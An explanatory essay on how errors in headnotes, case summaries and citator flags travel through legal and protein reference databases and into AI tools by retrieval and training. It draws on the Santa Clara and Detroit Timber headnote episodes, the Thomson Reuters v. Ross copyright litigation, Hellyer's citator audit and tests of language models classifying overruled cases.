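# Keeping authoritative reference databases free of AI-generated derivative text

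## Primary texts, summaries and the ways an error can travel

A reference corpus is a curated collection of texts or records that people consult as authoritative. Databases of court decisions are the main example here; others include encyclopedias and protein sequence archives. Nearly all of them hold both primary and derivative text. The primary text is the authoritative source, such as a court's opinion or a statute. Derivative text is anything that an editor or a machine has written from the primary text and stored with it, such as a summary, a list of keywords, a headnote (a short statement of a point of law in the case) or a flag warning that a later court has overruled the decision.

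Editors have written such additions, and made mistakes in them, for more than a century. AI programs now write case summaries for services such as CanLII, Canada's free law database, and Lexis, a commercial one, while other AI programs draw on the contents of such databases. A mistake can therefore pass from one program to another, with or without a lawyer in between, though how often this happens is an empirical question.

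### Where the authority comes from

*Authority and Authorities* (Schauer, 2008) describes authority as content-independent, meaning that a directive's force comes from its source. People usually accept other statements because they think the reasons for them are good. When New York's highest court decided in 1916 that a manufacturer could be liable to a consumer with whom it had no contract, the state's lower courts had to follow, including any judge who thought the rule a poor idea. Even a mistaken sentence in a ruling can bind lower courts until someone with the power to change it does so, whereas an editor's summary ordinarily binds nobody, even if it is accurate. A reader of a law database therefore needs to know which words are the court's.

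Official publishers take care to mark the boundary between primary texts and summaries. The Supreme Court of the United States' *Opinions of the Court* (2026) page carries each new decision as a "slip opinion", which the Court later replaces with an edited version that has the same page numbers as the bound volumes. Those volumes form the official series, the United States Reports. The electronic file of the series' *Reporter's Note* carries a Government Publishing Office signature attesting that nobody has altered the document since its release. The Reporter of Decisions, a court official, also prepares a summary called the syllabus, which appears below a notice that it "constitutes no part of the opinion of the Court".

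A notice of this kind has a limited effect, because sources also gain authority through use. Schauer argues that this happens by degrees, as lawyers and judges rely on them. English courts once refused to hear citations to living authors; the House of Lords cited one in 1945, and the ban gradually disappeared. Massachusetts's two appellate courts have cited one handbook on evidence more than a thousand times, and a lawyer there who ignored it would be taking a risk, although no statute makes it law. Likewise, if every lawyer in a field works from database summaries, those summaries will have some practical authority, regardless of the notice at the top.

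Protein archives have the same two layers. According to *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network*, each record in a sequence database consists of a biological sequence and metadata about it, including notes on what the protein does, and software produces a growing part of those notes. The line between opinion and summary matters more in law, because a lawyer has no source behind the opinion to check, whereas a biologist who doubts a record can, at least in principle, sequence the organism again.

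### How a language model takes in text

A text can enter an AI system in two quite different ways, and a correction reaches them differently.

One way an error can travel is through training. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes the training procedure. The model receives a passage and predicts each next word, or piece of a word, from those before it. The training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights to make the right word more likely. Repeating this over an enormous body of text produces a general model of language. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers collect, filter and de-duplicate the data before training, and refine the model for particular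 uses afterwards. The finished model is a set of weights rather than a collection of documents, so nobody can take a faulty document out of it.

The other way is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a term coined by researchers affiliated with Facebook. The system fetches documents when a user asks a question. In the Copyright Office's example, a user asks the AI assistant Claude which show won the top drama prize at the 2024 Emmys. Claude writes search queries, a search engine runs them, and the system adds the text of the top results to the prompt, which the model uses to compose its answer. The model's weights do not change. If someone corrects a document, the next answer can draw on the corrected version.

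### Four routes out of the database

In an invented case, *Arden v. Pell*, a trial court holds that a landlord who kept a deposit without giving written reasons owes the tenant twice the deposit. The landlord appeals, and the appeal court affirms the judgment. However, the summary stored with the appeal decision has "reversed" where it should have "affirmed". The opinion itself is correct, so anyone who opens it can spot the error in a minute.

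Suppose first that a landlord's lawyer in a later dispute reads only the summary and writes in a brief that the appeal court rejected double recovery. This is the oldest route, and it needs no AI. *Explaining the First Citation in Every Supreme Court Slip Opinion*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, explains the origin of the notice on the syllabus. In *United States v. Detroit Timber & Lumber Co.* (1906), counsel relied on an earlier case, *Hawley v. Diller*, but took its meaning from the Reporter's summary, which was more favourable than the decision. *How Not to Write a Syllabus* (2013) adds that these lawyers represented the federal government. The Court answered that the headnote was only the Reporter's understanding of the case and misinterpreted its scope. The mistake went no further because the judges knew the headnote was not the decision and checked the decision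 itself.

If nobody checks the source, an official body can adopt the error. A busy judge might copy the sentence about *Arden* from the landlord's brief into an order, which puts the false statement in a primary text issued by a court. Once the order is added to the database, an editor or a program summarising it will accurately report that the judge relied on the reversal in *Arden*, and checking that summary against the order will turn up nothing wrong. Errors can also be adopted by rule. The court noted in *Detroit Timber* that statutes in some states prescribed a different rule for headnotes, and where the law gives a headnote official force, a mistake in it has that force from the day of publication.

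Retrieval carries the error into AI answers. A tenant asks an AI legal assistant whether double recovery is available. The system fetches the summary of *Arden*, which is short and on point, and the model answers that the appeal court reversed. The answer includes a working link to a real case in a respected database. People in the field use "hallucination" for an AI answer that is false or that cites a source which does not support it. This answer is a hallucination because it is false, even though the model repeated the summary accurately. The remedy is grounding in the stricter sense that lawyers need, which means tying the answer to sources that govern the question as well as support the claim. Here the governing source is the opinion in *Arden*, not the summary.

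Finally, a developer may include the summary in a training set. One wrong passage among billions probably has little effect on the model, but repeated copies have more. Models memorise some of what they train on (researchers found that GPT-J 6B had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training data), and the U.S. Copyright Office lists duplicates in the data among the factors that appear to influence how much. An error that has already reached briefs, orders and web pages is therefore more likely to be memorised than one in a single record. Correcting the database afterwards does not change the model's weights, so to fix the error the developer would have to train the model further or have it look the case up.

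### Counting the copies

A rough calculation shows which parts of the process matter for the route through a lawyer's brief:

*wrong statements filed = summaries used × error rate × share of users who do not open the case × share of errors not caught*

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that lawyers in some jurisdiction use 100,000 summaries a year in preparing court papers, that 1 in 100 summaries gets the holding wrong, that a fifth of users never open the case, and that colleagues and other checks catch half of the remaining errors before filing. Lawyers would then file 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 100 wrong statements a year. Halving the error rate would reduce that to 50, and so would persuading half of the lawyers who never open the case to do so. But if the error rate halved and lawyers responded by skipping the case twice as often, the courts would still receive 100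 wrong statements.

The formula treats the four factors as independent, but they surely aren't. People may be more likely to skip the opinion when the summary is crisp and confidently worded, and an incorrect "reversed" is easier to catch than a subtly overstated rule.

The fraction given above for lawyers who copy from summaries without checking is a guess, but researchers have measured something similar in physics. In *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, Simkin and Roychowdhury examined misprints in citations to twelve celebrated papers. One of these papers had 4,301 citations, of which 196 contained a misprint in the volume, page or year. There were only 45 different misprints among the 196, and one appeared 78 times, which independent mistakes can hardly explain. Simkin and Roychowdhury concluded that scientists copy some 70 to 90 per cent of citations from other papers' reference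 lists.

In their model, copying also raises the error rate. Let *M* be the chance that a citer introduces a new misprint, and *R* the chance that the citer takes the details from the original paper rather than from someone else's list. The share of wrong citations settles at *M* / (*R* + *M* − *RM*). With *M* at 1 per cent and *R* at 20 per cent, both close to their estimates, that share is 4.8 per cent, nearly five times the rate of new misprints.

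This evidence has limits. A scientist can copy a reference and still have read the paper, as Simkin and Roychowdhury concede, and a wrong page number is very different from a misstated holding. Some of the misprints also came from the citation index, which is itself a reference database. When Simkin and Roychowdhury looked up 88 of the misprinted citations in the citing articles, 16 were correct there.

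A wrong statement in a brief that sits unread in a court file does harm once, in that case. It spreads through the corpus only if something stores it again where others will find it. *Theory of citing* (2011), a fuller version of the misprint model, counts how many times each misprinted citation was itself copied. If errors can also be corrected, that count yields a threshold at *r* = 1, where *r* is the average number of further stored copies that one stored error produces before somebody corrects it. If *r* is below one, each generation of copies is smaller than the last and the chain dies out. If it is above one, the generations tend to grow.

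The *Arden* example can be extended with more invented numbers. Fifty lawyers use the wrong summary in the year before it is corrected. Ten do not open the case, and five of the resulting misstatements get past every check and into court. One filing in ten leads to a new stored text, perhaps an order that repeats the claim. Then *r* is 0.5, and if every copy behaves like the first, the expected total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2 stored errors, including the original. If the correction instead takes four years, with use steady at fifty lawyers a year, *r* is 2. The original error produces two copies, those produce four, and the fifth generation has 32. The lawyers are no more careless in the second version, but the error stays up longer.

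Real copies will not all behave like the first, since far fewer people read a trial court's order than an appeal court's decision. Nor does an average above one guarantee spread, because a particular error may die out by luck and every corpus is finite. "Recursive contamination" means a loop in which AI-written errors enter a corpus, shape later text by people or machines, and return to the corpus. The phrase can blur the difference between a loop that exists, which one trip round is enough to show, and a loop that sustains itself, which requires *r* above one.

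When software copies a description from one database entry to another, no person reads it and has the chance to notice an error. *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction* reports 99 protein entries whose descriptions contain the word "Putaitve", a misspelling of "putative". Many of the proteins resemble one another, with 62 of them falling into eight families, so the likely cause is automated copying between entries. The typo is harmless and makes the copying visible, whereas a wrong function copied in the same way would look like any other entry. *Clustering the annotation space of proteins* warns that an early mistake can spread to the records of an entire family, and cites an analysis suggesting that errors may multiply exponentially as databases grow. An *r* above one would produce exponential growth, but the 99 entries are only evidence of copying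 and can't be used to estimate *r*.

### False, untraceable, or all the same

Everything so far concerns false statements, and people often run these together with two other kinds of damage that call for different remedies.

Suppose that the summary of *Arden* had been right. A website reprints it without the case name, a developer's cleaning program strips the page of its author and title, and a chatbot later gives the rule with no source. The statement is still true, but it has lost its provenance, the record of where a text came from, who or what wrote it, and what anyone changed. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that preparing data for training may remove this kind of information. A reader can no longer check the statement, and if a court overrules *Arden*, nobody will know which copies to update.

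Variety can shrink even when the statements are true and the sources are in place. If every lawyer and every AI tool starts from the same accurate, well-labelled paragraph about *Arden*, the points its author left out will drop out of legal argument, along with the older treatises and less-cited cases that used to supply them. In a related effect called model collapse, AI models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose variety and accuracy. Checking each summary against its opinion will not detect this loss, because each summary is accurate. Someone has to review the whole range of what people cite to notice, for example, that nobody has mentioned the dissent in *Arden* for years.

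## Headnotes in law reports, from 1886 to the Ross litigation

Lawyers relied on headnotes, and were sometimes misled by them, more than a century before anyone wrote one with AI. In 1886 an official of the Supreme Court of the United States put a constitutional rule into the headnote of a case that the justices had decided on other grounds, and judges later cited the case for that rule. In *Detroit Timber*, decided in 1906, the Court warned about headnotes. More recently, the publisher Thomson Reuters sued a start-up, Ross Intelligence, for using its headnotes to train an AI search tool. The court records from that lawsuit describe how editors write headnotes today and how a machine can learn from them.

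### Who writes headnotes, and how lawyers search by them

Outside the Supreme Court, which has its own Reporter of Decisions, most American headnotes come from private publishers. The young United States had few official law reporters, so commercial firms reported cases instead. One of these firms, West Publishing, is now part of Thomson Reuters, and its headnotes appear on Westlaw, a subscription research service. Elsewhere, AI programs have started to do some of the headnote writing.

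Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, describes West's instructions to its editors. A headnote should state a point of law from the opinion, with only the essential facts, in no more than 800 characters where possible. Editors generally keep to the court's own language, but each headnote must also make sense to a reader who doesn't have the opinion. This is sensible, since a search can return headnotes from dozens of cases and readers won't want to open every one. It also means the editors are trying to write something a lawyer can use without reading the case.

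West files its headnotes in the Key Number System, an index that divides the law into topics and gives a number to each narrower point. In the invented case of *Arden v. Pell*, an editor would write a headnote about landlords who keep deposits without giving written reasons, and file it under the number for tenants' deposits. A lawyer who has found *Arden* can look up the same number and get headnotes from other cases on the point, including any that a search for "deposit" would miss because the judge wrote "bond" or "security" instead. On Westlaw, the headnotes appear above the opinion, and each links to the passage it came from.

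If an editor misstates a point of law in a headnote, readers can catch the mistake by clicking through to the opinion. Misfiling is harder to notice. If an accurate headnote is filed under the wrong number, a lawyer who searches under the right one may never learn that the case exists.

### Santa Clara County and the railroad's fences

*Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* began as a tax dispute. A new California constitution, drafted in 1878 and 1879, let individuals deduct mortgage debt from the taxable value of their property but denied railroads the same deduction. Southern Pacific refused to pay, arguing among other things that the difference violated the Fourteenth Amendment. The amendment forbids a state to deny any person the equal protection of its laws, so the argument required that a corporation count as a person.

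The Supreme Court decided Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad (1886) without ruling on whether a corporation is a person under the Fourteenth Amendment. Justice John Marshall Harlan, writing for a unanimous Court, explained that the state board had assessed the railroad's property as a whole and had included the fences along the line, which only county officials had the power to assess. Nobody could tell how much of the total the fences accounted for, so the entire assessment failed. Harlan wrote that the Court should not decide constitutional questions of this kind unless it had to.

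The Reporter of Decisions, J. C. Bancroft Davis, nonetheless began his headnote with the constitutional question. He recorded that before the argument, Chief Justice Morrison Waite told the lawyers that the Court did not wish to hear argument on whether the equal protection clause applied to these corporations. "We are all of the opinion that it does," Waite added.

Judges later treated *Santa Clara* as a ruling on whether corporations were persons under the Fourteenth Amendment. Justice Hugo Black attacked the protection of corporations in a 1938 dissent, but even he wrote that the Court had "decided for the first time" in *Santa Clara* that the word "person" could include them. In 1949 Justice William O. Douglas called the case one of the most momentous of all the Court's decisions. Harlan's opinion had in fact decided the case on the tax assessment of fences, without ruling on the constitutional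 question.

Davis's letters suggest that he did not add the rule on his own initiative, although his past as president of a railway company might raise that suspicion. On 26 May 1886, sixteen days after the decision, he wrote to Chief Justice Waite to check that he had recorded the remark correctly. Waite replied that the note was accurate enough, and left Davis to decide whether to mention it in the report, "inasmuch as we avoided meeting the constitutional question in the decision". The historian C. Peter Magrath, who found the exchange, thought that without Davis's note the case would have been forgotten among thousands of dull tax disputes.

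The rule does not depend on the headnote today, because the Court ruled directly on the point, and reached the same conclusion, in *Pembina Consolidated Silver Mining Co. v. Pennsylvania* (1888). If Waite described his colleagues' views correctly, they would probably have reached it without Davis's headnote, so it is hard to argue that the headnote changed American constitutional law. But it damaged the record of where the rule came from, because lawyers have cited as a decision something that the justices agreed on before hearing any argument about it, and for which the report gives no reasons.

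Checking whether a headnote is true may not be enough to catch a bad one. Davis's statement was true, as far as anyone can tell, but it misled people because it stood at the head of a law report, where readers expect to find what the court held. An editor would have needed to check whether the Court had decided the point, as well as whether Waite had made the remark.

### Detroit Timber and the limits of a disclaimer

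Davis was still the Reporter in 1900, when the Court decided *Hawley v. Diller*. Government lawyers later relied on the headnote to that case in *Detroit Timber*. A federal law of 1878 let people claim public timberland. A claimant first made an "entry" and got legal title only later, through a document called a patent. Hawley and others had bought land from a claimant before the government issued a patent. The Court held that such buyers had less than legal title, and that the law did not protect them if the Land Department then cancelled the entry for fraud.

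The headnote restated this as a general rule that someone who bought before the patent was issued could not be a good-faith purchaser. The wording was useful to the government in *Detroit Timber*, a dispute over 44 tracts of timberland, because it seemed to defeat early buyers' claims whatever had happened afterwards. Justice David Brewer, writing for the majority, rejected the headnote as the Reporter's work and as a misreading of *Hawley*. Lawyers mainly remember the point about who wrote the headnote. The notice on each Supreme Court syllabus cites *Detroit Timber* for that point, making it the case the Court cites most often.

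Seven justices in *Detroit Timber* thought that the headnote to *Hawley* overstated the decision. Harlan, who had written the *Hawley* opinion, dissented, though his reasons may have had nothing to do with the headnote. Whether a headnote is wrong can be a matter of opinion, unlike whether a page number is misprinted.

The two episodes ended differently, probably because of who had a reason to object. In *Detroit Timber* the other side stood to lose land if the headnote was right, so its lawyers had a strong incentive to read *Hawley* closely. The headnote in *Santa Clara* matched what the justices already believed, so no one at the Court had much reason to complain. The Court's 1906 rule that headnotes are not its work did not clear up the earlier confusion. Black wrote about *Santa Clara* more than thirty years after that rule, and Douglas more than forty.

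### How Ross turned headnotes into training data

Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross after entering a competition to solve a problem using IBM's Watson computer. They wanted a program that would take a legal question in ordinary language and return the passages of court opinions that answered it. They had access to about ten million opinions, which copyright does not protect, but they lacked a large set of questions matched with good and bad answers to train the program to tell the two apart. Ross asked to license Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor.

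Ross then paid LegalEase Solutions to produce roughly 25,000 "Bulk Memos". Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, and the drafters labelled each passage great, good, topical or irrelevant. They used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions, and Montgomery-Reeves notes that the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had already linked to the headnote. Ross converted the memos into numerical data about the relationships among legal words. According to its lawyer, Ross used 80 per cent of the memos for the initial training and 20 per cent to validate the result.

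The real headnotes and questions are under seal, so Bibas (2025), the trial judge in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, showed how they relate with an invented example based on a well-known Supreme Court opinion on copyright. In the Court's sentence, "original" means *only* that the author created the work independently and that it has *at least* some minimal creativity. The invented headnote keeps both conditions but drops "only" and "at least", and the invented memo question follows the headnote almost word for word. The loss is slight here, but "only" ruled out any further condition, and the question used to train a program would lack that word.

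A false headnote could enter the training data by the same steps. A drafter turns it into a question, pairs the question with the passage that the headnote misdescribes, and labels the passage "great", so the program learns a bad match. The consequences would have been limited, though, because Ross's tool only returned passages from opinions and wrote nothing of its own. A user who got a bad match would have seen the court's own words and might have wondered why the tool returned them, which is much less dangerous than reading a confidently worded but false statement of the law.

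The editors had chosen which passages deserved a headnote, and Ross's program may also have learned from those choices to pass over the passages they had left out. If so, a lawyer who used both services to check each other had less independent confirmation than it seemed. The same could happen inside Westlaw, since Thomson Reuters also used the headnotes to train its own AI search function. Neither court had reason to measure such effects. Ross closed its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the litigation, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

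### Two rulings on who may copy

Thomson Reuters had sued in 2020. Bibas, an appeals judge sitting temporarily in the federal trial court in Delaware, at first left most of the dispute for a jury. In February 2025 he said he had changed his mind. He had compared 2,830 headnotes, one by one, with the matching memo questions and opinions, and found that in 2,243 of them the copying was too obvious for any reasonable jury to deny. These were the headnotes whose language closely tracked the question but not the opinion.

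This is much the same method Simkin and Roychowdhury used to trace copied citations by their misprints. Copying from a headnote is detectable where the headnote's wording differs from the opinion's. If an editor had kept the judge's words, no one could tell from the wording alone whether a memo drafter had taken them from the headnote or the opinion, and Bibas left headnotes of that kind for trial.

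He had no doubt, however, that even those headnotes were original enough for copyright. He compared the editor to a sculptor, who makes a work by choosing which marble to cut away. On this view, a headnote that quotes the court verbatim is still the editor's creation because the editor chose the quotation. He held that the Key Number System was original too, even if, as Ross alleged, a "rote computer program" made most of the organisational decisions.

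Ross also relied on fair use, the American legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh at least four factors. Bibas found that two favored Ross, because headnotes are not especially creative and Ross never showed them to its customers. He found that the two most important ones favored Thomson Reuters. Ross had copied for a commercial purpose very like Westlaw's own, and the copying could harm the market for legal research services and a potential market in training data for legal AI. Ross pointed to the public interest in access to the law, but Bibas answered that the opinions are freely available and the public "has no right to Thomson Reuters's parsing of the law".

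Ross appealed, arguing that the headnotes are not copyrightable and that its use of them had "radically promoted scientific progress", as Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025) reported. On 29 September 2026 three judges of the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against it. Montgomery-Reeves, who wrote the court's opinion, called the matter "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that the headnotes were original and that Ross's use was not fair. It reasoned that training an AI program was only an intermediate step towards a competing product, and TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the court as calling it "minimally transformative at best". The panel did not rule on the Key Number System, since Ross had not disputed its originality in the appeal.

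Claims Journal called this the first ruling of its kind by a US appeals court. It does not settle the lawsuits over chatbots, because Ross's tool was not generative, and Bibas had noted that only non-generative AI was before him.

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the appeal ruling, particularly its handling of the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there is hardly any other way to express the idea. Bibas had rejected this defence, reasoning that people can state a point of law in many ways. That is surely true in general, but an editor who has to be brief, accurate and close to the court's language has fewer options than most writers, so the argument for merger is strongest for the most faithful headnotes.

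### Protected and accurate are different things

Copyright determines who may copy a headnote and has almost nothing to do with whether the headnote is correct. To qualify, a text must be independently created and show a spark of creativity, and a headnote that states the opposite of the holding can meet that test as easily as a correct one. Under Bibas's method, copying might even be easier to prove for the incorrect headnote, because it would differ more from the opinion.

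The appeal ruling does mention accuracy. In a passage that TechSpot quotes, Montgomery-Reeves wrote that each headnote had to stand on its own "while accurately reflecting the corresponding opinion passage". She argued that meeting these demands takes judgement, which makes the result original. She did not need to determine how often West's editors succeed. Bibas compared thousands of headnotes with the opinions, but he was looking for signs of copying.

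MLex's *LexisNexis backs Thomson Reuters in US copyright case over headnotes* (2025) quotes LexisNexis, Westlaw's chief rival, as arguing to the Third Circuit that unpaid copying would weaken the incentive for "rigorous editorial review, quality control, and continuous updates" and flood the market with "uncurated AI outputs lacking accountability and provenance". The company predicted more research errors and "doctrinal drift", presumably meaning that accounts of the law would gradually depart from what courts had held. It thought courts, small practices and people without lawyers would suffer most.

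LexisNexis sells a competing research service with its own headnotes, so it gains from any ruling that protects headnotes. Its point about incentives is still plausible. Editors are expensive, and a publisher has less reason to pay them if a competitor can take their work for free. The warning about uncurated output does not apply well to Ross, whose customers received passages written by judges.

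The ruling may do little to limit machine-written summaries either. A company that cannot train on West's headnotes can still have an AI program summarise the opinions, which are free to copy, and a publisher that owns its headnotes can replace its editors with software. Copyright law allows both and does not require anyone to check the new summaries against the opinions.

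## Citators and the accuracy of their warnings

An accurate headnote can still mislead a lawyer if a later court has overruled the case. The text of the opinion doesn't change when that happens, so lawyers need a separate record of what later courts did. A citator lists the later decisions that cite a case and labels those that followed, limited or overruled it. These labels are derivative text, like headnotes, but they are harder to check. A lawyer can check a headnote by reading one opinion, but confirming that no later decision limited or overruled a much-cited case could mean reading hundreds.

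Frank Shepard, a publishing salesman, created the first American citator in the 1870s, according to LexisNexis' *Shepard's Outshines KeyCite as Reliable Citation Service for Legal Research*. LexisNexis now sells it as Shepard's, and lawyers still say "Shepardize" for checking a case. Westlaw introduced a competitor, KeyCite, in the 1990s, and Bloomberg Law offers a third, BCite. Access to Law's *Shepard's Citations* notes that online databases added decisions the printed Shepard's lists had ignored, including opinions that would never appear in print, and that citators vary considerably in how well they cover these decisions.

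### How a case gets its flag

The two main services, Shepard's and KeyCite, attach a symbol to a case and explain it with a phrase. Kirschenfeld (2016), in *Yellow Flag Fever*, explains that Shepard's uses a fixed, ranked vocabulary, while KeyCite takes its phrases from the language of the cases. In both, a red symbol means the case is no longer good law, and a yellow one means it has had, or may have had, some negative treatment. Shepard's also has orange for questioned validity, green for positive treatment and blue for a case that later courts have analysed.

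Suppose the state's supreme court overrules *Arden v. Pell*, the invented case about tenants' deposits, in a later decision, *Birch v. Cole*. A person or program has to find the references to *Arden* in *Birch*, read the surrounding passages, decide how the court treated *Arden*, and change the signal on *Arden*.

Shepard's and KeyCite rely on human editors to make or verify these decisions. *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* (Gao, 2025) describes an automated citator being developed by Free Law Project, the non-profit behind the free case-law database CourtListener. A program called Eyecite finds each citation, whether it is a full reference, a short name or just "id.". The system gives a language model the six sentences on either side of the citation and specifies whether they come from the lead opinion, a concurrence or a dissent, because a dissenting judge who attacks *Arden*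 has not overruled it. The model then classifies the treatment, explains its reasoning and rates its confidence.

So far the label describes only the relationship between *Birch* and *Arden*. To give *Arden* a single signal, a citator must combine the labels from every case that cites it. vLex's *Cert*, the help page for another commercial citator, explains that the service looks for the most negative treatment available. This is sensible because even fifty favourable citations cannot restore an overruled case. But one false "overruled" label can then put a red flag on a sound decision, and missing a single decisive citation can leave a case that is no longer good law without a warning.

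Some tools rely on judges to do the difficult reading. LawSites' *New Citators from vLex and Paxton* (2024) describes one called Bad Law Bot, which flagged a case only after a third court had cited it and noted the reversal. Its flags were highly accurate, but Ed Walters, a co-founder of the company that made it, said that the vast majority of overturned cases never receive such a citation.

### Hellyer's audit

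In 2018 Paul Hellyer, a librarian at William & Mary Law School, published an audit of Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite in the *Law Library Journal*. Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026), written by the head of a company with a rival citator, describes how Hellyer chose the sample. He started with 73 published decisions that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, issued in January 1984. He collected 357 pairings of one of these decisions with a later case citing it, where at least one of the three services had labelled the relationship negative. He then read the later opinions and assessed each relationship himself.

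All three services agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53 of the 357 relationships (15 per cent), and on the kind of negative treatment in 40. Disagreement does not show which service is wrong, and some of the negative labels were mistaken. Ambrogi (2026) reports in *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite With Its Own AI Case Law* that Hellyer's own reading gave overall failure rates of 33 per cent for Shepard's, 38 per cent for KeyCite and 72 per cent for BCite.

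These rates include relationships that a service omitted or labelled positive or neutral, but also much less serious errors, where it labelled a relationship negative but described it wrongly. A lawyer who sees "criticized" where the right phrase was "not followed" is still warned, so the rate for Shepard's does not mean that it leaves a third of overruled cases unmarked. In a 2019 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Kristina Niedringhaus adds that the omissions involved unpublished cases, which may matter less to lawyers. All three services had more trouble interpreting the later cases than finding them.

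The worst errors concerned four cases that the Supreme Court had later overruled. Each service misidentified at least one, and one service described three as something other than overruled. Four cases are too few to rank the services on their most serious errors, and BCite's much higher overall failure rate does not settle that ranking either. Still, a Supreme Court overruling justifies an editor's time more easily than almost any other event a citator covers.

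Hellyer also found that a misidentification could cause further errors in other citing relationships. In the invented cases, an editor might wrongly label *Birch* as having merely "distinguished" *Arden*, meaning that the court found the facts different and left the rule alone. A year later, a trial judge mentions in passing that *Arden* "did not survive *Birch*". The correct label for that remark is "overruling recognized by", but an editor who consults the existing record will find no overruling to recognise and may choose something milder. The second label then seems to confirm the first, and the database holds two copies of the error without any AI being involved.

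LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters and Bloomberg saw the results before publication, and Hellyer answered some of their criticisms in the article. An obvious objection is that the results depend on one reader's opinions. He replied that almost 90 per cent of the negative labels conflicted with at least one other service, and that citators "can be reliable or they can be idiosyncratic, but they can't be both". He also marked some relationships as ambiguous because reasonable experts might disagree about them. Demir and Canbaz (2026) later reused his data in *Validate Your Authority* and had 329 relationships left after removing the ambiguous ones.

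### The cases that every service misses

Hellyer's sample includes a relationship only if at least one service labelled it negative, so it omits any that all three missed. If such relationships exist, the true failure rates are higher than his figures. The sample also comes from one court and one month, and its decisions had more than thirty years to collect citations. Recently overruled cases raise the separate problem of how quickly a flag appears.

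The overlap between two lists can be used to estimate roughly how many items both missed. John Rizner, who led the development of Filevine's citator, looked up *Freedom Mortgage Corp. v. Engel* on the two main services, Westlaw and Lexis, and counted negative treatments in reported opinions. According to Ambrogi's article, Westlaw had 28, Lexis had 13, and the overlap was about 41 per cent. That fits 12 shared opinions out of 29 different ones, which means Lexis listed 12 of Westlaw's 28, or 43 per cent. If Lexis listed the same share of all the negative treatments that exist, the total is about 30, and the two services together missed only about one.

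The estimate assumes that the services miss things independently, which is doubtful because both are likely to miss an obscure passage. It also assumes that every label is correct, and it rests on one case that a competitor picked. But the same method applied to a large random sample would give lawyers information that Hellyer's design could not.

### Comparisons by the companies that sell citators

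LexisNexis regularly publishes comparisons of its own citator, Shepard's, with KeyCite. *Shepard's Signal™ vs. Westlaw® KeyCite®* (2026) compares the signals on the first 1,000 cases that both databases held from a search for "admissibility of evidence". Shepard's had a signal on 98.7 per cent of them, and KeyCite had a flag on 22.7 per cent. Most of this gap comes from Shepard's green and blue signals, which account for 72.1 per cent of the cases and have no KeyCite equivalent. Shepard's had actual warnings on 26.6 per cent of the cases, close to KeyCite's 22.7 per cent.

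Nobody in this comparison checked whether the signals were right. The two services put red signals on 2.6 and 2.4 per cent of the cases, but they could still disagree about which cases are bad law. LexisNexis nevertheless uses a similar count of flags in its advertisement *3x More Analysis with Shepard's®* to claim that Shepard's is "3x more accurate", although a service could do very well on that count by putting a green signal on every case.

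Filevine's evidence has a different weakness, which is that the company chose the examples to display its citator's strength. Filevine reports that its citator caught all 14 "silent" negative treatments in a test set, in which a later opinion undoes a holding without citing the earlier case, while KeyCite and Shepard's caught none. Services that start from citations will naturally struggle with these, and Filevine searches for similar reasoning in order to find them. Silent treatments are a real problem, but these 14 examples are weak evidence of how the citator performs on ordinary cases. In July 2026, TechBuzz News (2026) described Filevine's early figures as coming from small internal tests, with a broader benchmark still to come.

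### Can a language model do the editor's job?

Demir and Canbaz tested four language models on the 239 of Hellyer's relationships for which they could get the full text of the later case. They asked each model to classify how the later case had treated the earlier one. The best score was 79.1 per cent (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) on a simple scheme of five categories, from "neutral citation" to "invalidated", and 67.7 per cent (OpenAI's GPT-5-mini) on the detailed labels that citators use.

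The first score is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65 per cent. That answer was acceptable for 156 of the 239 relationships. The category that matters most to a lawyer is "invalidated", which covers overruled and reversed cases. Gemini missed nine of the 30 examples in that category.

Some of the model's mistakes would be forgivable in a human editor. When one court complained that a precedent led to inequitable results and refused to follow it, the model chose "criticized or questioned" instead of the expected "limited or distinguished". A more worrying kind of error puts a warning on a case that nobody has criticised. For example, a later court corrected a party who had read *Kail v. Heckler* too broadly, and the model concluded that the court had narrowed *Kail* itself.

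The model's 79.1 per cent does not show that it is better than Shepard's, because Hellyer's failure rates measure a different task. The model was given the right pair of cases and only had to classify their relationship, while the commercial services also had to find it. The paper also describes the models' input inconsistently, as selected paragraphs in one place and the whole opinion in another. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

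Language models have difficulty identifying overruled cases even when the court announces the overruling. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) gave five models the full text of Supreme Court decisions that had expressly overruled earlier ones, and asked which cases were overruled. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named every overruled case in 73 per cent of the 236 test items. GPT-5 did so in 71 per cent overall, but in only 35 per cent of the items with overrulings before 1882.

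One common error was to list only some of the overruled cases. *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled two precedents, but a model named only one, which in a citator would leave the other without its red flag. Models also picked a case that the opinion merely mentioned, which would flag a sound case and leave the overruled one unflagged. But the scores partly reflect how readily a model gave a definite answer. When Zhang and colleagues named both cases and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether one had overruled the other, it answered "unknown" 131 times out of 236.

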